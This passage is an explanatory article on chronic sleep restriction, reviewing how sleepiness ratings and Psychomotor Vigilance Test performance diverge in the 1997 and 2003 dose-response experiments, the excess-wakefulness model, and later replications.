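# Failure of Self-Assessment under Chronic Sleep Restriction

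## Sleep restriction and how its effects are measured

Chronic sleep restriction means getting some sleep, but less than one needs, for several or more nights in a row. When researchers limit healthy adults to between four and six hours in bed each night, the volunteers get worse at tests of attention and memory over the following days. In the best-known experiment (2003), the decline continued for two weeks. The volunteers' ratings of their own sleepiness rise early and then barely change. This raises the question of how far to rely on anyone's own judgement that they are fit to keep working, whether they are a lorry driver, a hospital doctor or, hypothetically, a brain emulation (a computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would).

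A sleepiness scale measures how sleepy people feel. It doesn't show whether they know how badly they are performing, and testing that properly requires asking them about their performance. *Sustained Reduced Sleep Can Have Serious Consequences* (2003), the press release in which the US government's National Institute of Nursing Research announced the 2003 experiment, goes beyond the sleepiness ratings when it describes subjects who "reported feeling only slightly sleepy and were unaware of how impaired they were". The levelling-off of sleepiness ratings is well documented, but the evidence that people cannot tell they are impaired is mixed.

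### Short nights, sleepless nights and the body clock

Total sleep deprivation is continuous wakefulness for at least one whole night. It is rare outside the laboratory, but sleep researchers have relied on it heavily because it quickly produces large impairments, as Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues explain in *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*. Its results do not necessarily apply to a series of short nights. In *Sleep debt*, Van Dongen, Rogers and Dinges (2003) describe total deprivation as a one-time disturbance and chronic restriction as a repeated one, and they suspect that the repetition exposes some regulating process in the waking brain that a single long period of wakefulness does not. So even if people judged themselves accurately after one night without sleep, they might not do so after the tenth short night.

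Experimenters set the time in bed, which is the hours allowed for sleep, and the volunteers sleep somewhat less than that. Two laboratories that recorded sleep with electrodes give an idea of the gap:

| Time in bed per night | Sleep obtained | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 3 h | 2.9 h | Belenky and colleagues |
| 4 h | about 3.9 h | Van Dongen and colleagues |
| 5 h | 4.7 h | Belenky and colleagues |
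| 6 h | about 5.5 h | Van Dongen and colleagues |
| 7 h | 6.3 h | Belenky and colleagues |
| 8 h | about 6.7 h | Van Dongen and colleagues |
| 9 h | 7.9 h | Belenky and colleagues |

The figures for 4, 6 and 8 hours are calculated from the share of time in bed that the volunteers spent asleep, which was 97%, 91% and 84% respectively. People sleep more efficiently when they have less time for it, so the groups differed less in sleep than in time in bed. The 6-hour group slept about an hour and a quarter less per night than the 8-hour group. A control group with 8 hours in bed is also noticeably less rested than one with 9, which can matter when two experiments seem to disagree.

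Alertness at a given moment also depends on two processes. One is homeostatic sleep pressure, the drive to sleep that builds during wakefulness and falls during sleep. *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance* (Van Dongen and Dinges, 2005) describes the fall as exponential, with pressure dropping faster when it is higher at bedtime, so even a short sleep relieves a disproportionate amount of it. If this description were complete, pressure would settle at a new, higher level within a few days of sleep restriction, and performance would level off too.

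Circadian phase is the position in the body clock's cycle of about 24 hours. The clock promotes wakefulness most strongly in the early evening and least in the early morning, so people who have stayed up all night do better the following afternoon than they did before dawn, even though they have been awake longer. Experimenters therefore compare people at the same time of day or average their results over the day.

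### The Psychomotor Vigilance Test

Most of the evidence on performance comes from a monotonous task called the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT). A person watches an empty red rectangle on a screen. After a random wait of 2 to 10 seconds, a yellow counter appears and starts counting up in milliseconds. The person presses a button as quickly as possible to stop the counter, and the reaction time stays on the screen for a second before the next wait begins. The test lasts ten minutes, with roughly ten signals a minute.

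Basner and Dinges (2011), in *Maximizing Sensitivity of the Psychomotor Vigilance Test (PVT) to Sleep Loss*, describe how their laboratory scores the test. A press is a false start if there is no signal on the screen or if it comes within 100 milliseconds of the signal appearing. A response that takes 500 milliseconds or longer is a lapse (other laboratories use "more than 500", which makes no practical difference). If 30 seconds pass without a press, the computer plays a sound to rouse the person and records a single lapse of 30,000 milliseconds.

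The other main score is response speed, the average of 1,000 divided by each reaction time in milliseconds. A reaction time of 250 milliseconds gives a speed of 4, and one of 500 gives 2. Averaging speeds keeps one very long reaction time from dominating the score. For example, if someone responds nine times in 250 milliseconds and once fails to respond for the full 30 seconds, the mean reaction time is 3,225 milliseconds, far from all ten actual times. The mean speed is 3.6, equivalent to about 278 milliseconds, and the missed response still counts as a lapse.

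The choice of PVT score affects what an experiment can detect. Basner and Dinges compared ten scores in 43 people before and after five nights with 4 hours in bed, using only sessions from noon onwards because people are groggy just after waking. They calculated each effect size as the average change within a person divided by the standard deviation of those changes. Lapses and speed-based scores had effect sizes between 0.88 and 1.21, while mean and median reaction time had markedly smaller ones. Yet about 40% of the 141 PVT papers they surveyed reported mean reaction time.

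Sleep loss slows people unevenly, with long delays appearing unpredictably among prompt responses. According to *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent*, a delay of more than 3 seconds is 95% likely to occur with the eyes closed, whereas the eyes are almost always open for responses under half a second. People presumably experience little of a delay while their eyes are shut, but PVT subjects see their response time after every trial, which is feedback that most jobs don't provide. If they still misjudge how much they have declined, a lack of feedback is not the reason.

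Results from shorter versions of the test are not interchangeable with those from the ten-minute version. Antler, Yamazaki and colleagues (2022), in *The 3-Minute Psychomotor Vigilance Test Demonstrates Inadequate Convergent Validity*, followed 83 adults through sleep restriction, total deprivation and recovery, and found that the 3-minute version did not track the full test closely enough to replace it. The threshold for a lapse can also differ. *Sleepiness and attention in sleep-clinic patients* used a three-minute test and counted any response slower than 355 milliseconds as a lapse.

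### Symbols, sums and the problem of practice

Two other tasks are common in this literature. In digit-symbol substitution, a key pairs each digit with a symbol, and the person uses it to match digits and symbols in a series of items. In serial addition and subtraction, the person sees two digits and a plus or minus sign in quick succession and enters the last digit of the answer. The score on both tasks is essentially the number of correct responses in the time allowed. Both depend more on working memory and mental speed than the PVT does.

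People get better at these tests with practice, which can hide the effects of sleep loss. The PVT largely avoids this problem. Van Dongen and Dinges report that over two weeks, rested volunteers got steadily better at serial addition and subtraction, while those with 4 hours in bed a night hardly improved. The restricted group never fell below its starting level, so an experimenter without a control group would have concluded that short nights did no harm. The volunteers arguably face the same problem, because they can compare their scores with last week's but not with what they would have scored if rested.

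### Sleepiness, rated and measured

On the Stanford Sleepiness Scale (SSS), a person chooses one of seven descriptions of how they feel at that moment. In the Wisconsin Sleep Cohort's *Stanford Sleepiness Scale* (2021), 1 is "feeling active and vital; alert; wide awake" and 7 is "almost in reverie; sleep onset soon; losing struggle to remain awake". On the American Thoracic Society's *Stanford Sleepiness Scale (SSS)* page, 7 has a slightly different meaning, because the person is "no longer fighting sleep". Step 2 includes being able to "function at a high level", so the scale also involves a small judgement about performance.

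The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) has nine steps, starting at "extremely alert", with 5 as neither alert nor sleepy. From 7 upwards the steps differ mainly in the effort needed to stay awake, with none at 7, some at 8, and great effort, "fighting sleep", at 9. On the BC Forest Safety Council's *Karolinska Sleepiness Scale* (2021), a form for forestry workers, the rating covers the previous five minutes; the review *Methods for Assessment of Sleep and Circadian Rhythms in Cardiovascular Research* gives the period as ten. That review treats 7 or more as a sign that performance may be impaired, and *Self-Reported Sleepiness after 2, 4, and 7 Consecutive Night Shifts*, a study of Danish police officers, notes that slow eye movements and changes in brain activity can already appear at 7. Still, a person who is slow and forgetful but has no trouble keeping her eyes open could truthfully answer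 6 or 7 for days.

Laboratories can also directly measure how readily a person falls asleep. In the sleep latency test that Belenky and colleagues ran twice a day, the volunteer lay down in a dark, quiet room with electrodes attached, closed her eyes and tried not to resist sleep. Staff ended the test once she reached stage 2 sleep (the stage after the first light doze), or after 20 minutes if she had not fallen asleep. The score was the time from lights out to the first 30 seconds of stage 1. This test measures how quickly a person falls asleep when she isn't resisting it, whereas during a PVT she is trying to stay awake, so the two results may not change together.

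### Four questions to put to a tired person

None of these instruments is a direct test of self-knowledge. For that it helps to separate four questions that everyday talk runs together:

- How sleepy are you? The answer is a sleepiness rating, such as the SSS or KSS.
- How well did you perform, or how well will you? The answer is a performance judgement.
- Was that particular response an error? Noticing it at the time is error awareness.
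- Are you fit to continue? The answer combines a forecast of performance with a view about how much risk is acceptable.

A person can get some of these right and others wrong. She might report correctly that she is moderately sleepy, have no idea how many signals she missed, and notice every arithmetic slip as she makes it. Whether she should carry on working also depends on the job, since a lapse rate that is tolerable in a filing clerk is too high for a train driver. Organisations often use a sleepiness rating in place of a judgement about fitness. *Fatigue Reduction*, a fact sheet from Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, treats people high on the KSS as unfit for safety-critical duties. That seems a sensible precaution at the top of the scale, but it doesn't establish that a worker who reports a 5 is fit.

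People's ratings of their own performance can also be ambiguous. Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, asked volunteers "How did you perform on the test?" on a scale from 1 (very poorly) to 9 (very well). They point out that a sleep-deprived person might mean that her result was terrible by her usual standards or pretty good considering the night she had, so the same performance could get very different ratings. They also distinguish rating a whole test from rating confidence in each answer. Whole-test ratings seem to depend more on what people believe about themselves, and they tend to be more overconfident.

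### Calibration, resolution and response bias

Calibration is how closely a person's overall estimate of their performance matches their actual performance. Sundelin and colleagues give the example of someone who expects to get 8 items right on a ten-item memory test but gets 5. Her calibration is poor because she is overconfident by three items.

Resolution is how well her confidence in each answer separates right answers from wrong ones, and it can't be determined from the totals of 8 and 5. Suppose she felt sure of eight answers and doubted two. Her calibration is the same whichever five answers were right, but her resolution depends on whether the doubtful ones were among them. If both doubtful answers were wrong, her doubts were informative, and rechecking answers she feels unsure about would help her. If both were right, then five of the eight she felt sure of were wrong, so she was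 more accurate when she felt unsure.

Response bias is a general tendency to give high or low ratings, whatever the quality of the answers. Suppose the same person becomes more cautious after a bad night and feels sure of only five answers. She again gets five right, so her calibration looks perfect. But if only two or three of the five she felt sure of are correct, her confidence is no better than chance at identifying correct answers. This matters for the experiments because sleep-deprived people typically rate their performance lower, as Sundelin and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work. Lower self-ratings after sleep loss could mean that people have noticed their own mistakes, or only that they expect to do badly when tired.

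## The dose-response experiments of 1997 and 2003

Before 1980, several researchers limited volunteers to about 4.3 to 6 hours of sleep a night for a week or more and reported little or no effect on their daytime performance. James Horne, a British sleep researcher, later proposed that only the first part of the night's sleep, which he called core sleep, is needed for essential repair, and that the rest is optional. According to Van Dongen and colleagues, he first put core sleep at four to five hours a night and then raised it to six. If the early experiments were right, people could sleep much less without their performance declining, so there would be no decline for them to overlook.

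Van Dongen (2003), in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, objected that the experimenters who found no harm had not kept their volunteers in the laboratory, so nobody could be sure that the volunteers slept only the permitted hours or avoided caffeine. In three later experiments, one from 1997 and two from 2003, researchers supervised their volunteers much more closely. The two from 2003 were dose-response experiments, in which the researchers gave different groups different amounts of time in bed and checked whether the harm grew with the amount of sleep lost.

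### A week on five hours a night

In *Cumulative sleepiness, mood disturbance, and psychomotor vigilance performance decrements during a week* (1997), Dinges, Pack and colleagues cut the sleep of 16 healthy young adults by a third, to an average of 4.98 hours a night for seven nights. At 10:00, 16:00 and 22:00 each day, the volunteers rated their sleepiness on the SSS, filled in a mood questionnaire and took a short set of tests that included the PVT, a memory test and serial addition.

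Participants' lapses became longer and more frequent over the week. They also reported more sleepiness, fatigue, confusion, tension, mental exhaustion and stress, and these ratings tended to change about a day before performance did. Both ratings and performance changed most in the first two days and the last two. Dinges and colleagues concluded that sleepiness had not leveled off by the end of the week.

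The volunteers felt worse slightly before their test scores fell, which doesn't fit well with the picture of people who feel fine while their performance declines. They also reported feeling more confused, which is closer than feeling sleepy to noticing that one's thinking has got worse.

All 16 volunteers had short nights, so the experiment had no rested group for comparison, and a week of laboratory nights and repetitive tests might account for some of the tension and exhaustion. Dinges and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.95 between the day-by-day rise in lapses and the results of sleep latency tests in an earlier experiment by Carskadon and Dement. That figure compares the averages of two different groups of people. Any two measures that drift steadily over a week will correlate strongly, so the correlation shows that the two curves have a similar shape, but not that the sleepiest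 individuals lapsed most.

### Two weeks on four, six or eight hours

Van Dongen's study lasted twice as long. It combined two experiments on a total of 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. In one, the researchers randomly assigned people to 4, 6 or 8 hours in bed for 14 nights. In the other, they kept a group awake for three nights in a row to compare the effects of short nights with those of no sleep.

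In the first experiment, according to the review by Van Dongen and colleagues, everyone got up at 07:30 throughout. After three baseline nights with 8 hours in bed, the 4-hour group went to bed at 03:30 and the 6-hour group at 01:30. Each of these groups had 13 people, and the 8-hour group had 9. All of them took the PVT every two hours while awake. The researchers averaged only the tests between 09:30 and 23:30, so the results leave out the small hours, when the 4-hour group was still up and probably at its worst. Van Dongen and Dinges describe what appears to be the sleepless group, 13 people who stayed awake for 88 hours and also took tests every two hours.

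Performance on all the tasks deteriorated cumulatively in the 4-hour and 6-hour groups, and less sleep meant a larger deficit. Van Dongen reports that 6 hours or less in bed led to deficits equivalent to "up to 2 nights" of total sleep deprivation. It is easy to take this as a result about six hours, but it covers both doses. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a summary of the study by a scheduling-software company, separates them:

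| Task | After 14 nights with 6 h in bed | After 14 nights with 4 h in bed |
|---|---|---|
| PVT lapses | Like one night without sleep | Like two nights without sleep |
| Digit-symbol substitution (working memory) | Like one night without sleep | Like two nights without sleep |
| Serial addition and subtraction | No equivalent given | Like one night without sleep |

Two weeks with six hours in bed impaired performance about as much as one sleepless night, and two weeks with four hours in bed about as much as two. These comparisons are rough because the sleepless volunteers were in a separate experiment, and volunteers were not randomly assigned between the two. On arithmetic, the deficit was largely a failure to improve with practice.

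The figures from Soon are second-hand, and the journal *Sleep* published a correction to the paper in 2004, so anyone quoting an exact value should check it against the corrected version. The rate of deterioration differed across the three groups on lapses (P = 0.037), digit-symbol substitution (P = 0.010) and arithmetic (P = 0.006). These tests compare all three groups at once, so a significant result doesn't establish that the 4-hour and 6-hour groups differed from each other, although the equivalences in the table suggest they did.

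Accounts differ slightly on whether lapses increased in the 8-hour group. Soon reports no reliable upward trend (P = 0.45), while Van Dongen and colleagues, in their review, found a rise that was marginal even after 14 days but statistically significant (P = 0.013). The first analysis tested for a slope, and the second tested for any difference among the daily averages. The group slept only about 6.7 hours a night, so some of its nine members may well have been slightly short of sleep.

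Sleepiness ratings followed a different course from performance, rising when the short nights began and increasing only a little after that. Soon reports a rise of about one step on the SSS over 14 nights in both the 4-hour and 6-hour groups, compared with more than two steps over three nights without sleep. The two groups' slopes did not differ significantly on the SSS (P = 0.75) or the KSS (P = 0.22). With 13 people in each group, these results can't show that the two doses felt the same, and the KSS result in particular leaves room for a modest difference.

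Soon also gives a "curvature" for each set of ratings. On the SSS it was 0.86 for the sleepless group, which is close to a straight line, and 0.24 for the groups on short nights. The corresponding KSS values were 0.81 and 0.16. If curvature is the power to which the number of days is raised, which fits Soon's description, then a value of 0.24 means that slightly over half of the two-week rise in SSS ratings had already happened after the first short night. On a straight line, the first night would account for one fourteenth. The ratings levelled off but continued to rise slowly.

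The brain recordings resembled the ratings more than the test scores. Delta power, the strength of the slow brain waves in non-REM sleep, is a common measure of homeostatic sleep pressure. Van Dongen reports that it responded at the start of sleep restriction and then hardly changed. Recordings from the waking brain also showed no sign of a dose-dependent build-up, although they came from only six people per group. If ratings of sleepiness mostly reflect sleep pressure, the volunteers may have been describing their state quite accurately, and the open question is why their performance got worse.

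The volunteers and their conditions were also unusual. According to Soon, only 6 of the 48 were women, and the sleepless group was all male. None of them worked or consumed caffeine or alcohol during the study. Those who had slept longer at home tended to deteriorate faster, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.29), and Soon's P value of 0.048 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.1.

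### A week on three, five, seven or nine hours

Belenky and colleagues, at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, studied an older group of 66 volunteers, 16 of them women. The volunteers were aged 24 to 62, and all held commercial driving licences. They stayed in the laboratory for two weeks. After two days of training and one baseline day, each was allowed 3, 5, 7 or 9 hours in bed a night for seven nights, and then had three recovery days, again with 8 hours in bed a night. They took the PVT and rated their sleepiness on the SSS in the same session, four times a day between 09:00 and 21:00.

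| Time in bed | PVT speed over the seven days | PVT lapses | SSS ratings | During the three recovery days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 h | Fell throughout | Rose throughout | Rose | Ratings back at baseline, speed still below it |
| 5 h | Fell, then seemed to level off | Above baseline on the last two days | No significant change | Speed still below baseline, lapses still above it |
| 7 h | Dipped slightly, then seemed to level off | No significant change | No significant change | Speed below baseline on the second and third days |
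| 9 h | No change | No change | No significant change | No change |

The mismatch is clearest in the 5-hour group, whose speed was significantly below baseline from the third day onwards while its sleepiness ratings never changed significantly. The decline was not trivial. Given the statistical threshold Belenky and colleagues applied, the group must have had at least four more lapses per test on the last two days than at baseline, out of roughly a hundred signals.

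This result has a weakness, because a significant change in one measure and a non-significant change in another do not show that the two changes differ significantly. In the 3-hour group, two days had to differ by 0.44 of a step on the SSS to count as significantly different, and a smaller rise in the 5-hour group could easily have gone undetected. The 5-hour group was also small. Technical problems left PVT data for only 56 of the 66 volunteers, including 13 in this group, two of them women. The group's lapses did not differ significantly from those of the 7-hour or 9-hour group on any day, so the evidence of decline comes mainly from comparing the group with its own baseline.

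Because the PVT displays each reaction time, people in the 5-hour group could see their slow responses at every session. Belenky and colleagues separately analysed each person's fastest 10% of responses and found that these had slowed too, so sleep loss did more than add occasional lapses to otherwise normal performance. This slowing could be hard to spot. For someone whose best responses take 200 milliseconds, the smallest significant drop in speed would bring them to about 211, a change few people would notice across a week of varying reaction times.

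In the 3-hour group, ratings and performance did move in the same direction during restriction. Ratings were above baseline from the second day, and were higher on days five and six than on day one. But even after several nights of less than three hours of sleep, the group's average rating stayed in the lower half of the seven-step scale.

During recovery, the 3-hour group felt normal before it performed normally. After the first 8-hour night it rated itself no sleepier than at baseline, and this remained so for all three recovery days. Its speed improved sharply after that first night but then stopped improving, and was still significantly below baseline on the third day. This seems to be stronger evidence of a mismatch than the 5-hour group's result, because the 3-hour group's ratings clearly responded to the extra sleep. They rose significantly during restriction, then fell significantly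 before speed had recovered.

The 5-hour group showed no significant recovery in three days. The 7-hour group is harder to interpret because its speed was significantly below baseline only on the second and third recovery days, when it was getting more sleep, and not on any day of restriction. Boredom after nearly two weeks in the laboratory seems an unlikely explanation, since the 9-hour group was just as confined and stayed at its baseline.

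Belenky and colleagues also ran the sleep latency test, which did not separate the groups as reliably as the PVT. At baseline, after three nights with 8 hours in bed, the volunteers took an average of 6.3 minutes to fall asleep, close to the range that doctors consider pathological. Belenky and colleagues suggest that some people simply fall asleep easily, whether or not they need to. The volunteers may also have arrived short of sleep, in which case a volunteer who returned to baseline would still be mildly tired.

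### Steady decline or a lower plateau

The two experiments gave different results on whether performance keeps getting worse. In Van Dongen's study, lapses accumulated almost linearly over 14 days at both 4 and 6 hours in bed. Belenky and colleagues found continuous decline only in the 3-hour group and concluded that the brain adapts to moderate restriction, stabilising performance at a reduced level. They put the minimum sleep needed for this adaptation at about four hours a night. They suggested that the adaptation caps what the brain can do and wears off slowly, which would explain the poor recovery.

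If performance falls for a few days and then holds steady, sleepiness ratings that rise for a few days and then hold steady track it quite well. The gap between them widens only if performance keeps falling after the ratings level off.

Van Dongen's 6-hour group provides the most direct test of Belenky's threshold. These volunteers slept about five and a half hours a night, well above the threshold, so their lapses should have levelled off, but over two weeks they did not. The results may differ because a week is too short to tell a plateau from a slow decline. The 1997 volunteers, who slept about as much as Belenky's 5-hour group, changed most at the beginning and end of the week, so an experimenter who stopped on the fifth day might have reported a plateau.

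The choice of score probably also contributed to the difference between the studies. Van Dongen counted lapses, whereas Belenky's 5-hour group levelled off in speed. That group's lapses did not significantly exceed the baseline until days six and seven, which looks more like a gradual build-up. The evidence therefore favours continued decline over two weeks, at least for lapses, but it comes mostly from one laboratory and from groups of 13.

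Volunteers in the 1997 experiment and in Belenky's also rated their sleepiness differently, although both groups slept just under five hours a night for a week and used the same scale. Ratings rose cumulatively in the 1997 experiment but not significantly in Belenky's. The 1997 volunteers were younger. Belenky's were licensed commercial drivers, who may have been more used to short nights or less inclined to admit to sleepiness, but this cannot be checked with the data from either experiment.

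### The excess-wakefulness model

Van Dongen also looked for a single quantity that would predict lapses in all four conditions, including the sleepless one. The amount of lost sleep did not predict them. According to Soon, the sleepless group lost about 23 hours of sleep over three days, far less than the 4-hour group lost over 14 days. If lost sleep determined impairment, the 4-hour group should have been much more impaired, but its deficits never exceeded those of the sleepless group.

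Van Dongen proposed counting time awake instead. In this model, a night's sleep buys a limited period of stable wakefulness, which the researchers estimated at 15.84 hours. Every waking hour beyond that is excess, the excess adds up from day to day, and lapses increase almost in proportion to the total. If we treat time in bed as sleep, the totals after 14 days are:

| Time in bed | Awake per day | Excess per day | Excess over 14 days |
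|---|---|---|---|
| 8 h | 16 h | 0.16 h | About 2 h |
| 6 h | 18 h | 2.16 h | About 30 h |
| 4 h | 20 h | 4.16 h | About 58 h |

The sleepless group had the 15.84-hour allowance only once, after their last night in bed, and every waking hour beyond it counts as excess. At 23:30 on the days following the first, second and third sleepless nights, they had been awake for 40, 64 and 88 hours, an excess of about 24, 48 and 72 hours. The 6-hour group's total of 30 hours is therefore nearest to one sleepless night, and the 4-hour group's total of 58 lies between two and three. These matches are close to the equivalences the researchers observed.

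For people who sleep every night, the excess-wakefulness model is equivalent to an ordinary sleep-debt model. Someone who sleeps s hours is awake for 24 − s, which exceeds 15.84 hours by 8.16 − s. That is also the shortfall from a sleep need of 8.16 hours. In their review, Van Dongen and colleagues fitted a sleep-debt model to the three groups on restricted schedules and found nearly the same need, 8.2 hours. The two models differ only for the sleepless group. Over three days, a sleep debt of 8.16 hours a day adds up to about 24 hours, whereas the excess-wakefulness model gives 72. The claim that one quantity explains both partial and total sleep loss depends on counting the sleepless group's total as 72 hours.

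Charles Czeisler, a sleep researcher at Harvard, challenged the rule in an editorial in *Sleep*. He pointed out that it treats any sleep of four hours or more as if it reset the system and allowed almost 16 hours of stable wakefulness, while no sleep allows none. He asked how much a sleep shorter than four hours would allow. He also suggested that the sleepless group had declined so quickly because it got no slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, while the volunteers on short nights kept most of theirs.

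Van Dongen and Dinges replied with data from nine more people, who spent 2 hours in bed a night for three nights and slept for 1.77 of those hours. If that sleep had supported the full allowance of 15.84 waking hours, the excess would have been 6.39 hours a day. The volunteers did worse than this predicted, so the researchers reduced the allowance in proportion to slow-wave sleep. The nine volunteers had 29% as much slow-wave sleep as the people in the 4-, 6- and 8-hour groups, and 29% of 15.84 is 4.59 hours. With this allowance, their lapses fit the same pattern as everyone else's. The adjustment is reasonable and follows Czeisler's own suggestion, but the researchers made it after the original rule had failed and tested it on the same nine people. They acknowledged that it did not prove that slow-wave sleep was the cause.

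The average threshold has another problem. In their reply to Czeisler, the researchers subtracted recorded sleep rather than time in bed. Doing the same for the original groups gives 14-day totals of about 60 hours for the 4-hour group, 38 for the 6-hour group and 20 for the 8-hour group. The 8-hour group's total is almost as large as the excess after one sleepless night, yet the group's lapses barely rose.

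The model fits the data well because it allows each person a separate threshold. Soon reports that the model explains 83% of the variation in lapses. For the closely related sleep-debt model, Van Dongen and colleagues report that the share drops from 82.6% to 21.9% if everyone is assumed to have the same sleep need and the same vulnerability to sleep loss. The thresholds vary widely between people, with a standard deviation that Soon gives as 3.58 hours. If they follow a normal curve, about a third of healthy young adults would need either less than 4.6 or more than 11.7 hours of sleep, which is hard to believe. The personal thresholds probably also capture other differences between people.

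Soon also describes each person's threshold as closely matching the hours they were usually awake at home. The average difference was only 0.1 hours, but its standard error was 0.5 hours across 24 people, which implies that individual mismatches of two or three hours were common. The model summarises the groups well, but a particular person could not rely on 15.84 hours awake or 8.16 hours asleep as a safe limit.

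### Whether the volunteers were unaware

Van Dongen infers from the sleepiness ratings that the volunteers were "largely unaware of these increasing cognitive deficits", because their performance continued to worsen while their ratings hardly moved. This assumes that a volunteer who noticed her performance getting worse would have rated herself sleepier. Nothing in the experiment supports that assumption, because the SSS and KSS measure only sleepiness. A volunteer could know that her reactions were slower than last week and still truthfully report that she felt no sleepier than yesterday.

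A high sleepiness rating doesn't show that people are aware of their impairment, just as a low one doesn't show that they are unaware of it. The sleepless group's ratings rose by more than two steps, but its members were rating how sleepy they felt, and they may or may not have known how many signals they were missing.

The wording of the SSS gives the inference some support. Step 2 mentions functioning at a high level, so a volunteer who noticed a serious decline should have moved up at least a step or two. The volunteers did move up by about one step. Whether that was too little depends on how many steps a given decline warrants, and the scale sets no fixed number of lapses per step.

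The sleepless group offers a rough comparison. Its ratings rose by a little over two steps in three days, in a nearly straight line, or about 0.8 of a step after one sleepless night and 1.4 after two. The 6-hour group ended the fortnight with about as many lapses as people have after one sleepless night, and its ratings had risen by about one step, so by this measure it was not underrating its sleepiness. The 4-hour group had about as many lapses as people have after two sleepless nights, but its ratings had also risen by only about one step, so it underrated its sleepiness by perhaps half a step. These figures are approximate and come from small groups, and they treat the steps of the scale as equal, which nobody has shown them to be.

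On this reading, the 6-hour group's ratings differed from its performance mainly in timing. The ratings jumped at the start, when lapses were still few, and then stayed almost flat while lapses increased. The 1997 volunteers' ratings also changed before their performance did. A supervisor who watched only for changes in the ratings would have seen a warning on the first day or two and very little afterwards, and could not have told from the size of the rise who was getting four hours in bed and who was getting six.

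## Later sleep-restriction experiments and recovery

If sleepiness ratings diverge from performance over a run of short nights, the gap should reappear when researchers repeat the experiment or change the schedule. Several teams have done this since 2003, but not all measured both ratings and performance, and most of their experiments lasted well under two weeks.

Banks, Jones and colleagues, including Van Dongen and Dinges, came closest to repeating Van Dongen's experiment (*Long-term influence of sleep/wake history on the dynamic neurobehavioural response*). Their volunteers had five nights with 4 hours in bed, then one night ranging from no sleep to 12 hours in bed, then five more nights with 4 hours. Rabat, Gomez-Merino and colleagues (2016), working in France, gave young men a week of 4-hour nights (*Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes*).

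Other researchers changed the timing of sleep or the setting. Dang, Feng and colleagues (*Timing of restricted sleep*, 2023) compared people who slept only in the first half of the night with people who slept only in the second half. Koa and Lo (*Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, 2026) allowed only 2 hours of sleep a day, either in one block or split into six naps. Verhoef, Smolders and colleagues (*Sleepiness and Fatigue as Consequences of Cumulative Sleep Restriction*, 2025) worked outside the laboratory. They had volunteers sleep 4 hours a night and asked them repeatedly during the day how they felt.

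| Experiment | People | Sleep allowed | Sleepiness ratings | Performance | Did the two diverge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and colleagues | 62, plus 8 rested controls | 4 h for 5 nights, twice | KSS rose, fastest at first | PVT lapses rose almost in a straight line | Yes, in the shape of the curves |
| Rabat and colleagues | 12 men, no controls | 4 h for 7 nights | KSS rose from 3.2 to 4.7, nearly all of it by day 4 | More lapses and slower responses from day 1 | Partly |
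| Dang and colleagues, late sleepers | 35 on short sleep in both groups together, plus 33 controls | 4 h from 03:00 for 2 nights | No sleepier than controls | More lapses than controls | Yes |
| Dang and colleagues, early sleepers | As above | 4 h from 23:00 for 2 nights | Sleepier than controls | Mostly not significantly worse than controls | Yes, in the opposite direction |
| Verhoef and colleagues | 17, each also tested on normal sleep | 4 h for 3 nights | KSS rose from day 1 to day 3 | Not tested | Unknown |
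| Koa and Lo, one block | 19, plus 52 rested people from an earlier experiment | 2 h, once | Above rested level in the morning and late afternoon | Slower than rested people, with more lapses, all day | In the early afternoon |
| Koa and Lo, six naps | 21, same comparison group | 6 × 20 min in one day | Above rested level in the morning and early afternoon | Worse than rested people until late afternoon | Not clearly |

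### Ratings that flatten while lapses rise

Banks and colleagues gave participants the PVT and the KSS every two hours and averaged the results between 10:00 and 20:00. Lapses rose almost linearly over the first five nights of restricted sleep, while sleepiness ratings levelled off sooner, as Van Dongen had found. This replicates the earlier result, but not independently, because the two teams share two senior members.

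The ratings rose again during the second run of short nights, however, though more slowly than during the first. Lapses also built up more slowly the second time. Banks and colleagues describe the two measures as following broadly the same course, with more of a curve in the ratings. It would therefore be an exaggeration to say that the ratings stayed flat while lapses rose steeply.

Midway through the experiment, after five short nights, Banks and colleagues kept five volunteers awake for a whole night. These volunteers' sleepiness ratings jumped the next day, so the short nights had left them plenty of room to report more sleepiness. This is evidence against the possibility that the curve reflects volunteers nearing the top of the scale.

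In the French experiment, the mean KSS rating was 3.2 at baseline, 3.8 after one short night, 4.7 after four and still 4.7 after seven. Most of the rise came in the morning. The average rose from 3.3 to 5.4 at 10:00, but only from 3.3 to 4.0 at 16:00, which was not significant. Performance also suffered more in the morning. Rabat and colleagues gave the men a ten-minute reaction test, much like the PVT, at 08:30 and 18:30. Lapses were above baseline from the first day in the morning, but only on the seventh day in the evening. The men therefore felt sleepiest at roughly the time of day when they performed worst, which counts in favour of the ratings.

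By the seventh evening, the 12 men were lapsing more than at baseline, even though their afternoon ratings hadn't risen significantly. I would not put much weight on this, because the ratings came two and a half hours before the test, and in a sample this small a real rise of three quarters of a step could easily miss significance.

The men's ability to stay awake appeared to keep declining after their sleepiness ratings had levelled off. Four times a day they sat in a dimly lit room and tried to stay awake for 40 minutes. They lasted 38.8 minutes on average at baseline, 34.3 on day four and 28.8 on day seven. Between days four and seven they lost 5.5 minutes, while their average rating moved by less than a tenth of a step. If that further decline is real, it weakens one defence of Van Dongen's volunteers, that they described their sleepiness accurately and only their performance kept worsening,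 because the ratings would be missing part of the sleepiness itself. But Rabat and colleagues compared each day with baseline and did not report a test of day four against day seven, and the averages have standard errors of around three minutes, so the further decline could be partly chance.

### The same short sleep at different times of night

Dang and colleagues tested everyone at 13:00, 17:00 and 21:00 after two nights with 4 hours in bed. After each PVT, the volunteers rated words such as "sleepy" on a scale from 0 to 100. Together, the two short-sleep groups averaged 9.2 lapses per test, compared with 2.4 in the controls, but reported almost the same sleepiness, 35.5 compared with 33.2.

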